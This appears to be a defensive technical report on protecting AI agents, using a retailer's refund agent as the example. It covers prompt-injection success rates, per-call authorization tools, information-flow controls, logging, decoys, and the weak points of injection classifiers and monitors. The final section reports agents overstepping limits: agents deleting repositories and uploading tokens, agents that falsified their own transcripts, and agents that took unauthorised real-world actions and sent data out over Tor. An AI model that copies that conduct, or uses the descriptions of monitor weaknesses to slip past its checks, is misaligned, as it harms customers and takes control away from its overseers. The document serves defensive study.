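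| Model | Fixed goal, one attempt | Fixed goal, three attempts | Incorrect result, one attempt | Incorrect result, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 13.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

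GPT-5.6 Sol failed about four times as often as Opus 5 with the nearby goals, although the two look equally safe when judged by fixed goals alone. Attacks aiming for a harmful result succeeded less often than those aiming for an incorrect one, working against Sol 2.1% of the time within one attempt. The models seem to have become more likely to avoid actions that look dangerous, which doesn't help when the planted instruction is to do something ordinary but wrong.

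Meta-SecAlign, an open model trained specifically to resist injection, had the same weakness. It failed on 1.6% of the fixed goals and 9.6% of the nearby incorrect ones. The benchmark counts only cases where the agent reached the planted text, so an attacker whose text the agent might never read would succeed less often.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks that fraudsters use on people. At a retailer, for example, an attacker could leave a polite note in a support ticket that gives the customer's "updated" bank details. A support worker might fall for the same note, and a filter that searches for suspicious commands would not flag it.

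### Why a low rate still matters

A customer can file another ticket after a failed attack, at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt had a 3.77% chance of success, OpenAI's average for indirect attacks on Sol, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after 18 attempts and a 95% chance after 78. At a success rate of 0.05%, the attacker would need nearly 1,400 attempts for an even chance, and the retailer would be much more likely to notice them.

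Real attempts are not fully independent, as results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, show. VentureBeat reports figures from the model's system card for an agent that operated a computer through the screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after ten attempts and nearly 100% after 200, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%. Evidently, almost every attempt failed in some test situations, while an early attempt succeeded in others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

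In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts without any safeguards. What an agent reads and does can therefore matter as much as which model it runs on, and a success rate from one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. Even zero successes in 200 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

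An attacker can also spread attempts over many targets. Suppose that 20 of the retailer's 20,000 monthly tickets contain planted text and the agent obeys 3.77% of it. The attacker would succeed about nine times a year. If each success produced a £200 refund, the retailer would lose £1,800 a year and might reasonably accept the loss. But if each one changed a customer's payout account, the fraudster would receive every refund owed to that customer until somebody noticed.

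## Checking each action against rules outside the model

Even a model that rarely obeys planted text will sometimes obey it, so a company also needs a way to stop a harmful tool call after the model produces it. Per-call authorization does this by checking, outside the model, whether each tool call is allowed with its actual values. For example, before a refund goes out, the software that runs the agent's tools can compare the amount and the bank account with rules the model can't change.

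### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

Developers give each agent a list of tools, but the list doesn't determine whether a particular use of a tool is allowed. Mellafe Zuvic calls this kind of control capability gating and argues that it is not authorization. The retailer's agent pays legitimate refunds every day, so the refund tool has to be on its list. But the list doesn't distinguish a £30 refund for a broken lamp from £150 sent to a stranger's account. Most software also checks the form of each value, for example that the amount is a number, but a fraudster's account number also has the right form.

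In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic audited three toolkits for building agents. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex are general-purpose, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit covered the path of a tool call through each toolkit's public code, from the model's output to the tool running.

LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool the model names, usually check the format of the values, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these functions don't reliably block calls. LlamaIndex works in much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports the error to the model and continues, without treating it as a security event. Developers can add a step in which a person approves calls, but none of them includes one by default.

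Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and uses a key whose permissions the company can restrict. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, customer and payment the model supplies.

None of the three checked the values in each call against a policy by default. Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed model output containing a call to change a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain executed it in a mock payment system. A second demonstration produced the same result with LlamaIndex.

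This is a gap in the defaults rather than a bug, and the audit doesn't present it as a vulnerability. A general toolkit can't include a list of the bank accounts each retailer considers legitimate, so the retailer has to write that rule. The audit covered only particular versions of the public code, and Stripe's remote servers may run more checks.

### ScopeGate's five stages

ScopeGate is Mellafe Zuvic's program to fill this gap. It sits between the model and the tools and contains no language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same answer. The table shows how it would work at the retailer.

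| Stage | Rule | A call that ScopeGate would deny |
|---|---|---|
| Tool scope | The tool must appear in the policy | A change of payout account, if the policy for customers' conversations omits that tool |
| Allowed values | Restricted values must be on an approved list | A refund to an unknown bank account |
| Money ceiling | The amount must be an ordinary number from zero up to the limit | A £950 refund |
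| Protection against repeats | A call that changes something must come with a key from the surrounding software | A refund without a key |
| Default denial | Only a call that passes every stage may run | Any call that causes an error in the check |

The key in the fourth stage identifies one operation. If a network fault makes the software send the same refund twice, the payment system can recognise the key and pay only once. ScopeGate checks only that the key is present, so the payment system has to catch the duplicates.

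The approved list is useful only if the model can't influence it. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly, and that the policy stay fixed throughout a conversation. The retailer shouldn't use one list of all its customers' accounts, because the agent could send one customer's refund to another's account. When a customer logs in, the software could load only that customer's orders and bank account from the payment system.

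This scheme can't handle a genuine change of payout account, since the new account is never on the list. The support manager could enter the number in an ordinary form, outside the conversation. Alternatively, *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, lets a person approve one exact call, including all its values, for a single use. If text in a ticket then swaps in a fraudster's account number, the call no longer matches what the manager approved. If the swap happens before the manager sees the request, the approval step prevents the fraud only if the manager notices the wrong number.

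### How 500 small refunds get through

A £150 refund to a real customer whom the retailer owes nothing passes all five stages. The tool is in scope, the account belongs to the customer, the amount is under £200 and the key is new. A sample rule from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, would also allow the refund, because any user with the right role can issue refunds under $200.

Siu and colleagues explain that a rule about a single call can't solve this, because the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and why. For example, two refund calls may have the same amount and form even though one customer returned a coat and the other returned nothing.

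If fraudsters obtain 500 such refunds of £150, the retailer loses £75,000, and ScopeGate approves every one. The retailer therefore also needs cumulative limits. With a daily limit of £5,000 on the agent's total refunds, the software would refuse the 34th refund of £150. A limit of £300 per customer would force the fraudsters to use at least 250 accounts to obtain all 500 refunds. Staff should take over when the agent reaches its daily limit, because otherwise a fraudster could use up the allowance and leave honest customers waiting.

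AWS has sold both kinds of rule since August 2026. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the per-call rules in March. They run at a gateway, a program that an agent's requests to its tools pass through, and they check each request separately. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the example of an agent that gets past such rules by placing a series of orders, each just under the approval threshold. The newer rules, written in a language called Dogwood, can add up the spending from earlier calls and deny a call that would exceed the budget.

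Such totals are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers at the same time under a $5,000 cap. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero and it allows all three. If it adds up requested transfers, it denies the third. AWS's automated reasoning tools also can't verify rules of this kind, though they can verify its simpler ones.

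A bigger problem for the retailer is that AWS's totals cover only one session, a group of requests that the caller labels with the same identifier, and look back at most 24 hours. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count. AWS also has a limit that follows each user across sessions, but it counts requests, processed text and connection time rather than money. So 500 refunds in 500 conversations could get past both limits. The retailer should keep the running total in its payment system, which handles the refunds from every conversation.

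### Checking whether a refund is due

A cumulative limit caps the loss but doesn't identify the improper refunds. *ToolFence* (2026) comes closer by restricting where the values in a tool call can come from. Before the agent reads any outside text, a separate model that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions writes a plan. The plan sets how many times each tool may run and the required source of each sensitive value, such as a particular field in the result of an earlier lookup.

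The retailer could use this method to block any refund for an item that the warehouse has not scanned as returned. But some customers are entitled to a refund without returning anything, for example when an item arrives broken, and the only evidence may be a photograph.

Google offers a more flexible check for rules that are hard to write as code. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the preview that Google released in November. A second language model checks each proposed tool call against the user's request and company rules written in plain English, and the call runs only if it satisfies both. In one of Google's examples, an agent reads a planning document that contains a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The second model blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

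Google Cloud's documentation also includes a rule against automatic refunds over $75, which the judge applies to an $89 order. Ordinary code could enforce that limit more reliably. The judge would be more useful for deciding whether a customer's explanation meets the returns policy. But it reads the conversation history, so an attacker's text could influence it too.

Google acknowledges that the judge's verdicts may vary, and advises companies to try the judge in a mode that only records its verdicts before letting it block anything. The judge also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. Many chat products stream their responses, so the retailer would have to change how its agent receives the model's output before relying on this check.

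Google recommends its judge as an addition to fixed access rules, and AWS has also combined the two approaches, starting from fixed rules. In June, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (AWS, 2026) announced that AWS's gateway rules could also screen text for prompt injection and sensitive data. *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026) reports that the identity company Okta has also entered the market with a gateway that decides in real time whether an agent's action may go ahead.

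### Tests of fixed rules

ScopeGate blocked every unauthorised call in its tests, but the tests were small. The first used a fixed set of 48 attempts to get a forbidden call past the check, with tricks such as look-alike characters, misspelled tool names and strange amounts. None succeeded against the final version.

An earlier version of ScopeGate accepted "not a number", a special value that computers use for the result of an impossible calculation. That version only checked whether a value was greater than the limit, and for "not a number" that test always comes out false. The current version requires a finite number within the permitted range.

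In the second test, another model, GLM-5.2, attacked ScopeGate over 40 rounds and received the reason for each denial. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. Of the other 11 rounds, nine produced malformed output and two produced harmless calls, which ScopeGate allowed.

Mellafe Zuvic also tested ScopeGate with a mock payment agent on WhatsApp. Two cheaper models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, each attempted the fraudulent payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked every attempt. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in a control test, but ten calls are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms.

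ScopeGate always gives the same answer to the same call, so testers learn more from varying their attacks than from repeating them. One developer's 48 ideas and one model's 29 attempts leave many attacks untried, and a flaw like the "not a number" bug goes unnoticed until someone thinks of it.

*Before the Tool Call* (2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a standard for checking tool calls before they run. It also reports 4,437 decisions from 1,151 sessions of a public challenge in which people tried to trick an agent. When the model was the main defence, social engineering worked 74.6% of the time. At the highest level, where fixed rules made the decision, none of 879 attempts succeeded and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize. The two figures come from different levels, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.

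The people who wrote the standard also ran the challenge. In *APort Vault* (2026), they replayed human-written attacks against 14 models from eight laboratories while varying how the system enforced its rules. They name a study by Zhu and colleagues as the closest independent work. That study reached a compatible conclusion about payment agents by analyzing the design rather than replaying attacks. No independent experiments have yet tested fixed rules for payments.

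### SEAgent and the path behind a call

ScopeGate examines a call without considering what led the model to make it. SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues built to stop the escalations they had defined, instead tracks how information flowed between tools, documents and agents before the call. Its standard rules mostly ignore the values in the call because an attacker may control them.

SEAgent depends on labels that someone assigns in advance. A tool's labels record what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and whether its results are private or trustworthy. Document stores have labels for privacy and trustworthiness, while agents have labels only for trustworthiness. As the system works on a request, SEAgent builds a graph with an arrow for each message or tool result. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path leading to that tool against SEAgent's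 rules.

Ji and colleagues used four rules in their tests:

- Untrusted results from an external tool must not lead to a write or execute action of moderate or high sensitivity.
- Highly sensitive personal data must not flow to the email tool.
- Text from an untrusted document store must not lead to any tool above low sensitivity.
- An untrusted agent must not reach such a tool, either directly or through other agents.

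The last rule stops the malicious search agent in the smart-home attack. The lock agent it recruits is trusted, but the path began with an untrusted agent, so SEAgent blocks the call.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, 39.14% of attacks worked against an unprotected agent, 0.82% against IsolateGPT and none against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in an extended version of the InjecAgent benchmark that included poisoned documents. Between 7% and 80% of those attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, depending on the type. The evidence for the fourth rule is a case study because the researchers had no large benchmark for attacks through other agents.

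On a third benchmark, API-Bank, SEAgent raised no false alarms on tasks with one or two tools and two on tasks with three or more, a rate of 5.13%. In both cases, an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to save health data or book an appointment. Labelling Wikipedia as trusted would have prevented these false alarms, although anyone can edit it. The checks took less than a hundredth of a second on average. In a separate test with SEAgent's memory feature, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68% overall, and from 74% to 50% on tasks with two tools.

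The false-alarm rate could be much higher at the retailer. Its agent looks up the order before paying almost any refund, and the result may include the customer's delivery note. If the retailer labels the lookup as external and untrusted, the first rule blocks nearly every refund, but if it labels the lookup as trusted, the rule won't stop instructions in a delivery note from triggering a refund. The retailer would do better to split the lookup into a trusted tool that returns only prices and dates and an untrusted tool that returns notes.

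### The cost of tracking information

Such rules can also block a lot of useful work. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent that plans its actions before reading outside text. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks, and 0.4% of attacks succeeded. With information-flow control also in place, which restricts where data from each source may go, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of tasks. In that test, the added control cut completed tasks by almost half and improved security very little, because planning first had already stopped nearly all the attacks.

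Tracking where a value came from also doesn't establish that it is true. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compared seven defences against attackers who plant false data rather than commands. These attacks worked 49.1% of the time with no defence. CaMeL, which separates planning from outside text, cut that to 25.0%, and turning on its data-flow tracking lowered it only to 23.1%. SEAgent is not in the reported comparison, and its own perfect scores come from attacks that plant instructions.

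The retailer could use both kinds of check. SEAgent's rules would stop a delivery note from triggering an action that nobody asked for, and ScopeGate's list would stop a refund to an unknown account even when every source looks trustworthy.

### Poisoned models and injected instructions

A backdoor from false tickets and an instruction hidden in a delivery note reach the model by different routes, and the retailer would investigate them differently, but both can move money only by making the model propose a tool call. If that call would send a refund to a fraudster's account, ScopeGate denies it, whatever led the model to propose it, because the account isn't on the list.

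A rule about bank accounts doesn't depend on knowing the backdoor's trigger, so it can block the call even if scanners and accuracy tests miss the backdoor. The model stays poisoned and will keep generating the call, but each denial gives the retailer a reason to investigate.

The tests of this idea used injected text or fixed outputs to simulate a compromised model, not a model with a real backdoor. ScopeGate should still contain a backdoored model because it applies the same code to every call it receives, but this reasoning covers only forbidden calls. If a backdoor makes the agent pay £150 refunds to customers who aren't entitled to them, each call looks acceptable and only the cumulative limits apply.

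SEAgent doesn't offer the same protection, because Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate their privileges only when prompted by an attacker's text. Suppose the support manager types an ordinary request that happens to contain a backdoor's trigger, and the model responds by changing a payout account. Nothing on the path from the manager to the agent to the payment tool is untrusted, so none of the four rules applies, and SEAgent allows any call that no rule forbids. A customer who asks the agent for something they aren't allowed to do poses a similar problem, since the rules describe tools, agents and documents but not what each user may do.

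### Calls that bypass the check

Rules can block only the tool calls they check. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, two researchers presented a weakness in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel. Forkast's *CoreBreak* reports that the part of this software that runs tools would accept data formatted as a tool call even if no model had produced it. A check on the model's output would miss such a call, so the retailer should check each call immediately before the tool runs.

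Attackers can also use stolen credentials to bypass the gateway. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026) describes an attack chain in which one malicious prompt could lead to credential theft and the compromise of other agents in the same AWS account and region. If the retailer's payment system accepted the agent's login from anywhere, a thief could send it requests directly. The payment system should accept requests only from the gateway, and enforce the £200 limit and the daily total itself.

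ScopeGate can run inside the agent's own program, in a separate program beside it, or at a central gateway. Mellafe Zuvic considers these equally secure as long as every call passes through the check. But if the check runs inside the agent's program, an attacker who can run code there can bypass it, so a separate gateway is safer for payments.

### Harmful text and tampered rules

A check on tool calls doesn't cover what the agent writes to people. A poisoned model could tell customers that they have no right to a refund, or give them a fraudster's phone number, without calling any tool. The retailer would have to look for such messages in the conversations.

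The rules can also be wrong or rely on data that an attacker has changed. If a fraudster has used a stolen staff login to change a customer's payout account, the software will load the fraudster's account as the approved one, and ScopeGate will allow every refund to it. A similar failure would occur if the retailer used past tickets to decide which customers may have refunds without a return, because the false tickets that poison the model would also loosen the rule meant to restrict it.

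Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model output in the policy guards against part of this, but current tools make the ban tempting to ignore. AWS lets staff describe a rule in plain language and automatically converts the description into a formal rule, and Ji and colleagues had a language model propose SEAgent's labels before people corrected them. These shortcuts save work, but the person who approves the result has to read the finished rule. If the refund limit is set at £2,000 when the company meant £200, the check will allow refunds of up to ten times the intended limit.

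## Detecting attempts while the system is running

A model with a backdoor can pass every test before release, and a £150 refund can satisfy every rule on tool calls even when the retailer owes the customer nothing. The retailer therefore also has to watch for attempts as they happen and keep the records needed to work out afterwards what went wrong.

### What to record for each tool call

If a fraudster gets the agent to change a payout account, the payment system's log records only that the agent's account made a permitted change. To reconstruct the attempt, the retailer needs a record of every call the agent proposes, including calls the rules deny.

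| What to record | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person | The support manager's login, the Slack integration, the internet address, and the date someone linked the accounts | Who was asking, and how did the software identify them? |
| Agent | The support agent, using its own payment login | Whose permissions applied? |
| Versions | The November model and the hash of the system prompt | Had anyone just changed either of them? |
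| Sources read | One ticket, one order record and two policy pages, with their hashes | What outside text could have influenced the call? |
| Proposed call | A change of payout account, with the customer and the old and new account numbers | What was the agent trying to do? |
| Rule applied | The payout rule, its version and the reason for the denial | Did the check work as intended? |
| Result | No change | Is there anything to undo? |

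Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, recommends that logs always identify the person, the agent and the running program separately, not as one general account. He also recommends recording the task and who passed the work to whom. The record of delegation matters when agents recruit each other. In AppOmni's attack on Now Assist, a log of only the second agent's actions would show an administrator making a permitted edit. The log would reveal the attack only if it also showed that another agent had asked for the edit after reading an outsider's ticket.

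The agent must not be able to write to these logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in one incident had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The logs will contain customers' addresses and bank details, so the retailer also has to restrict who can read them.

### Poisoned model, injected document or stolen identity

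Suppose a customer complains that someone has redirected their refunds, and the log shows that the agent changed the payout account during a conversation with the support manager. The record would differ depending on the cause.

| In the record | Poisoned model | Injected document | Stolen identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | The manager's usual login | The manager's usual login | A new account link or an unfamiliar address |
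| Request | Something else, such as a summary | Something else, such as a summary | The change itself |
| Sources read | Nothing that asks for the change | A ticket or page that asks for it | Nothing unusual |
| Versions | Similar cases begin with one model release | Similar cases involve the same text, whatever the model | No pattern |

Investigators can test the explanations by replaying the conversation on a copy of the system that isn't connected to real payments. If the agent no longer makes the call when they remove one ticket, text in that ticket probably caused it. If it no longer makes the call when they switch to an older model, the newer model is suspect. If an impostor posed as a manager, the agent will usually make the same call in each replay because it is following the impostor's request, so the best test is to phone the real manager.

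A single replay proves little, since a model can respond differently to the same text. Removing a delivery note stops the call whether the note contains a backdoor's trigger or an injected instruction, so investigators would then have to read the note and try it on a model they trust. An ordinary phrase that affects only the retailer's own model suggests a backdoor, although the trusted model may just be better at resisting injection. If the supplier's original model was already poisoned, all of the retailer's versions will behave the same way.

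### Signals that something is wrong

Denied calls are the easiest signal to collect, because the software that checks each call already produces them. One denial may be a typing mistake, but five in a day that involve the same unknown bank account, in conversations with five different customers, are much less likely to be innocent. Denials don't reveal an attacker who makes only permitted calls.

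New account links matter most when suspicious activity follows them. Most are harmless, because employees get new phones and join new chat services. But if a new link to an administrator's account appears at 2 a.m. and is then used to start an agent nobody has used for months, someone should investigate immediately.

An unusual sequence of tool calls can reveal that an agent is no longer doing its assigned task. The retailer's agent normally looks up one order and then issues one refund. It has no reason to read 40 customers' orders in a conversation about one parcel, even though its account has permission to read every order.

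Decoy records are fake customers, files or passwords that no legitimate task needs. *Optional Traps* (2026) applies this old security technique to AI attackers, using ordinary fake assets and a decoy credential. Some other defences hide instructions in the decoys to confuse an attacking model. *Optional Traps* avoids this so that the defence doesn't depend on how a particular model reacts. It also notes that few studies have compared systems with decoys to equally well-protected systems without them.

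*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for decoy credentials. If there are m real credentials and k decoys, and a thief picks one at random, the chance of an alert is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the chance that the monitor misses a stolen decoy. With five real credentials, 15 decoys and a 5% miss rate, the chance is 71%. It can fall close to zero if the thief can tell which ones are real, for example because a settings file names the password that the agent uses.

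Decoys work better against people who browse widely. If 1% of the retailer's customer records are fake, someone who reads 300 at random has a 95% chance of opening at least one. A fraudster who wants one specific customer's address will probably never open a decoy. The retailer also has to exclude backup and reporting jobs from the alert, since these read every record.

A change in behaviour after a model update can reveal a poisoned model that passed the checks before release. Suppose that 2% of the retailer's 20,000 monthly tickets, or 400, normally end in a refund without proof of return. Chance would typically move that number by about 20 either way. A jump to 460 after an update deserves an investigation, but a backdoor that causes ten extra refunds a month would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. Christmas could also cause a jump to 460. The retailer can allow for this by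 running the old and new models side by side for a week, with customers assigned to them at random.

### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier is a small model that checks each tool result before it reaches the agent and estimates how likely the result is to contain planted instructions. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software drops the text or sends it to a person for review. Companies like classifiers because they can add one without changing the agent.

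*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 detectors on the kind of text that agents actually receive. The study first replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a model, so every result was harmless. It then inserted known attacks and labelled any result that changed as injected. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, it put the attacks in product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

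The table shows five of the classifiers. The first two results columns use each classifier's normal threshold, and the others use a threshold that produces false alarms on 1% of harmless text. BIPIA is an older benchmark of attacks in emails, tables and code.

| Classifier | False alarms, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks stopped, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
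|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A company that chose a classifier by its BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which caught almost no attacks on AgentDojo and would have stopped most of the harmless tasks. PIGuard labeled a message confirming a password change as an attack with full confidence. Across all 15 classifiers, the false alarm rate on harmless tool results ranged from zero to over 90%.

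Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA examples. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught those no more often than the nine it wasn't trained on (52.1% against 55.8%). Horizon-Labs was trained on none of the attacks, but it was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool results. So a classifier seems to need training on the form of text it will check more than on the specific attacks it will face.

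This also makes vendors' own figures hard to use. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that false-alarm rates below 1% on a classifier's own test set occur because the training and test data match. The retailer could cheaply run a more useful test by applying a classifier to several thousand old order records and counting how many it flags.

A general-purpose model can also act as the judge, using the user's request as context. Liu's two judges caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the two agent benchmarks with 1% false alarms, which was worse than the best classifiers. A judge's performance depends heavily on its prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four wordings, and the results ranged from 11% of attacks caught with 1.4% false alarms to 93% caught with 18.9% false alarms.

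Liu used fixed, published attacks, and attackers who adapt to a classifier would lower its detection rate. Liu also set each 1% threshold on the same harmless text used for the test, which inflates the results.

### Behavioural baselines

A behavioural baseline describes what an agent normally does, so that software can flag departures from it. Because this method looks at the agent's actions, it can in principle catch an attack whatever the cause, unlike an injection classifier.

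*TraceAegis* (2025) builds its baseline from records of an agent's past runs and checks whether each new run fits it. It scored above 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct. However, the share of correct alerts depends on how many attacks the test contains, so the retailer can't tell from a high F1 score how many false alarms to expect in ordinary traffic.

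*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) reports false-alarm rates for a detector trained on sessions labelled harmless or attacked. The method converts the values and responses in each tool call into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, which the detector uses to classify sessions. On one dataset, the detector caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and wrongly flagged 7.1% of harmless ones. On another, with subtler attacks and only two or three calls in a typical session, it caught 64.3% and wrongly flagged 27.4%. The retailer's refund conversations are probably closer to the second dataset, at least in length.

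Zavrak also tested the detector without the content, using only the tools' names, the length of the responses and a coded fingerprint of the values. It ranked an attacked session above a harmless one only 64% of the time, compared with 92% with the content and 50% for guessing. A company that keeps customers' details out of its logs for privacy therefore loses most of its ability to detect attacks this way.

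Even with the content, one version of the detector caught only 21 of 57 sessions in which the attacker had changed nothing except the values passed to a tool. Swapping one account number for another is this kind of change, and it hardly alters the meaning of the call. An approved list of bank accounts catches the swap every time, so the retailer shouldn't replace that list with a baseline.

Reusing training tasks in a test can inflate a detector's results. When the test did this, the detector without content appeared to rank sessions correctly 90% of the time, because it had learned which tools went with which task. The retailer should ask a vendor whether the test used tasks that weren't in the product's training data. Zavrak's detector also needs the whole session, so it can support an investigation but can't stop a payment.

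Some attacks behave no differently from legitimate activity. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on company computers, built pairs of programs that ran the same script and connected to the internet in the same pattern. One program in each pair was an agent and the other was a harmless program, and they differed only in the service they contacted. The study concludes that it is more useful to ask whether a tool is authorised, which a company has to determine from its identity and policy records. The retailer has the same problem when an impostor uses a manager's stolen identity to change a payout account. The call may be identical to one the manager would ordinarily make, with only the login record differing.

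### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a large company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, 10 of them hostile, and a detector catches 90% of hostile calls with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. It raises 9 true alerts. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,990 calls, which is about 1,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of calls that are hostile. Here it comes to 0.9%, or about one alert in 112. If each takes five minutes to check, the company needs ten or eleven people who do nothing else all day, and after a hundred false alarms they may stop looking carefully.

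A better detection rate would hardly help, because catching every hostile call would add one true alert and leave all the false ones. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would help more, leaving about 100 false alerts beside the 9 true ones. But most of the false-alarm rates measured above are much higher than 0.1%, and a classifier with a 1% rate would produce 10,000 false alarms a day at this volume. In *From Noise to Signal* (2026), a language model that read computers' security logs caught 45 of 51 anomalies, compared with 16 for the standard tool Wazuh, and wrongly flagged 2 of 24 normal cases. At that rate, a million normal events would produce about 83,000 false alarms.

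The number of false alerts also depends on how many calls the agent makes. If the retailer's agent makes five calls for each of its 20,000 monthly tickets, a 0.1% false-alarm rate means about three false alerts a day, which one person could easily check.

**Combining signals** removes many of the false alerts. Suppose the large company has a second signal, such as a recently linked account, that is present in 80% of hostile calls and 1% of harmless ones. If staff look only at calls with both signals, they see about 7 of the 9 true alerts and 10 of the 1,000 false ones. They miss two more attacks, but 17 alerts a day is manageable, and two in five are real. This works only if the two signals produce false alerts for different reasons. If the first detector's false alerts come mostly from new employees, whose accounts are also recently linked, far more than 10 will remain.

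Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, shows the same trade-off on real traffic. In its auto mode, a classifier screens the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced this mode as standard on several paid plans. According to a summary of Anthropic's tests by the website gu-log (2026), the classifier's first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and adding a second stage cut this to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

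Weak signals can also become strong evidence of an attack when they are correlated. Intruders broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, and according to SANS, a security training organisation, each of their early probes was too minor for anyone to escalate an alert. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that used a language model to sort security signals and connect related ones.

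Staff can rank the remaining alerts by possible harm, multiplying the estimated chance that an alert is real by the money at stake. An alert with a 0.5% chance of being real and £20,000 at risk has an expected loss of £100, so it should come before one with a 5% chance and a £150 refund at risk, which has an expected loss of £7.50. A fraudster who takes many small refunds would always rank at the bottom, so the retailer should add together the expected losses from alerts that share a customer or bank account.

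For the most harmful actions, the software could hold the call until someone has checked it. A false alarm then delays a genuine customer, which is acceptable for a change of payout account but not for a parcel enquiry. Attackers may also try to lengthen the queue. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) describes a warning from the security company Infoblox about attackers who generate plausible but harmless events until real intrusions get lost among them. Ranking alerts by harm gives some protection, because trivial alerts stay below serious ones however many there are.

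### Agents that overstep without an attacker

An alert about an unauthorised action can be correct even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such cases. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a code repository. In others, agents uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster or tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these actions to the model being overeager.

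The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found more serious behaviour in July 2026. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project. The institute's *Incident Report* states that nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. General network monitoring triggered an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, when data left through the anonymity network Tor. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

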